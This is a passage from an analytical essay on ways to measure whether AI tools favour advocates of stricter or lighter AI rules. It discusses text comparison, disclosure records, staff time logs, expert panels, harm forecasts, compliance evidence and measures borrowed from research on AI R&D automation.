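Campaigners also use text comparison, which can easily become one-sided. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026), two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, compared the European Commission's proposed changes to its data protection and AI laws with the positions of large technology companies and found many similarities. A fuller test would also have compared the proposals with the positions of groups that wanted strict rules, and counted the companies' requests that the Commission ignored. Where an agency publishes both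 a draft and a final version, researchers could do this by listing each change and checking which side had asked for it.

### Before and after, disclosure and staff time

Researchers could also compare similar rules from before and after AI tools arrived, such as state AI bills from 2022 and 2026, but any difference could come from other changes in those years. In Europe, for instance, the two monitoring groups estimated that the digital industry's annual lobbying budget rose 33.6% in two years, from €113 million to €151 million. If rules became lighter over that period, the extra money could explain it even if AI had no effect.

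A sudden change in one AI company's rules would be a cleaner test. When Anthropic dropped its ban on using Claude to lobby officials about legislation, for example, groups that relied on Claude gained a use that other companies' customers may already have had. A researcher could check whether the groups relying on Claude then sent more submissions or won more of their requests. But groups that wanted to lobby with AI could have switched to another company earlier, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

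Lobbying records currently show very little about AI use. Bertrand and colleagues note that American lobbyists do not have to disclose what they asked for. Keyword searches of the filings can also easily return irrelevant results. When cainhillier searched for lobbying on federal pre-emption, nearly all the results from before mid-2025 concerned banks and other financial institutions. Suresh and colleagues found that most disclosure in the EU's register of lobby groups is voluntary, with little oversight.

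A law could require lobbyists to report how many messages AI drafted, how many it sent without a person reading them, and whether it chose the recipients. Asking only whether they used AI would soon be useless, because nearly everybody would say yes. The main confounder would be honesty, since a group that reported all its AI use would look more dependent on AI than a rival that reported none. If the honest groups were mostly on one side, the public record would overstate that side's share of AI use.

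Records of staff time would show directly how AI changes each side's work. They would also supply the figure missing from the worked example, the share of hours each side spends on text. A dozen groups on each side could log a month's work under a few headings, such as drafting, checking, meetings and fundraising, and do so again a year later. The main confounder would be politics, because a group would spend more of its week in meetings if a pre-emption bill reached the Senate floor that month, whatever tools its staff had.

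### Safer or only stricter

All these measures can show which side won, but not whether the winning text lowers the expected harm from AI. Strictness is much easier to measure than harm. *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) compares two automatic methods for finding regulatory statements in the roughly 180,000 legal acts that the EU and its predecessors published between 1952 and 2023. Counting these statements can track how dense and strict legislation is over time. But the count would rise if a bill required ten pointless forms, and it would barely change if a threshold moved just far enough to exempt the most dangerous model.

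#### Expert panels

Asking experts is the quickest way to score safety. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which experts judged 27 measures. Three stood out: independent audits before release, risk assessments before release, and reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered.

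These are ratings of perceived effectiveness, so they depend on who is on the panel. The survey's corresponding author has an address at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation. The ratings could still be accurate, but a lobbyist for lighter rules would dismiss them, just as supporters of stronger rules would dismiss ratings from a panel chosen by the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Experts in the subject also tend to have taken a side already.

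Researchers could let each side nominate half the panel, remove the names of a clause's sponsors before the panel reads it, and publish the two halves' scores separately. If both halves rated a clause as safer, that would be strong evidence that it is. The panel must also read the actual wording, because an expert who approves of incident reporting in general might score a "72-hour" rule highly without noticing that the 72 hours start only when the company confirms the incident.

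#### Forecasts of harm

Another approach is to ask people how likely a disaster is under each version of a rule. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a similar exercise with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. Participants also estimated the risk if governments or companies adopted various safeguards, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. For AI rules, forecasters could estimate the risk under a law with a 72-hour deadline and under the same law with a 15-day deadline.

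Nobody can check such answers. If a clause cut a 1.5% annual risk by a tenth, the expected wait for an epidemic would lengthen from about 67 years to about 74. Forecasters who favour or oppose stricter rules could exaggerate the difference with no chance that events would expose them.

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accurate prediction, did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, and their estimates moved closer together. A panel on AI rules could predict how many incidents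 developers will report in the RAISE Act's first year, or how many audits will find a serious fault. Its members' later answers about catastrophe could then be weighted by the accuracy of those predictions. This assumes that people who are good at predicting reports and audits are also good at predicting disasters, which is uncertain.

#### Compliance evidence

Once a law is in force, researchers can look at how quickly companies report incidents, what auditors find and whether companies fix it. But these measures can be misleading. A good reporting law might lead to more recorded incidents than a bad one, which would make its state look more dangerous. A law that defines "incident" too narrowly might show perfect compliance because hardly anything counts as one.

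A better measure is the share of incidents found by outsiders, such as journalists, customers or security researchers, that the developer had reported on time. If outsiders found 20 incidents in a year and the developer had reported 15 of them on time, the law was catching about three quarters of the incidents that came to light. Outsiders would still miss the best-hidden incidents. They would also find more at famous companies than at obscure ones, so the figure would be more reliable for the largest developers.

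Each method would be more credible if researchers set its scoring rules before the contest began. An expert who knows her own side wrote a clause will find it easier to believe the clause is safe.

### Borrowing measures from AI research

AI companies need to answer a similar question about their own work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether AI speeds up research that makes models more capable more than it does research that makes them safe. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure. They propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation, and recommend several for comparing the two fields. People who study the dispute over AI rules could adapt four of the 14.

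| Measure for AI companies | Counterpart for the dispute over AI rules | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on safety tasks and on capabilities tasks | Models' scores on drafting a new duty and on drafting an exemption | Tests leave out ambiguous goals and work with other people |
| Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, by team | The same estimates from policy staff on each side | People misjudge their own speed |
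| Software that logs how researchers spend their time | The same logs for policy staff | Priorities change for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Number of researchers on each team | Number of advocates and lobbyists on each side | Funding changes the number too |

Chan and colleagues also suggest experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. They consider these more objective than staff surveys but much more work. In policy, the results for AI alone would help show which side saves more money. If a model alone could draft exemptions as well as a lawyer but needed a lawyer's help to write new duties, the side that mostly wants exemptions would save more.

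They advise reading the measures together because each has flaws that the others can reveal. Suppose staff at stricter-rules groups say that AI has doubled their speed, but their time logs show that the hours they used to spend drafting now go to checking the model's drafts. Their real gain is then smaller than they think. If the hours have gone into meetings with legislators instead, the groups may have gained influence that a count of their memos would miss. Headcount is particularly hard to interpret because Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so a group that benefits greatly from AI might hire more people.

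Answers to their survey question on hours saved may also depend on how long people have used AI. New users may exaggerate the benefits because the tool is new to them, while experienced users come to take them for granted. If one side had adopted AI a year earlier, the two sides could give different answers even if both saved the same amount of time.

Campaigners have further reasons to mislead. A group raising money may want donors to think its opponents have better tools, and few organisations want rivals to see how they spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting and industry-wide totals for sensitive figures. Similarly, a university that both sides trusted could collect time logs confidentially, check a few against calendars and sent messages, and publish only an average for each side.

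Outsiders can do some of this work without anyone's permission. Chan and colleagues note that they can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn, and the Center for AI Policy essays used this method to count researchers and advocates in 2025. Repeating that count and including the side that favors lighter rules would give the contest model a better starting ratio than the invented 1 to 4.
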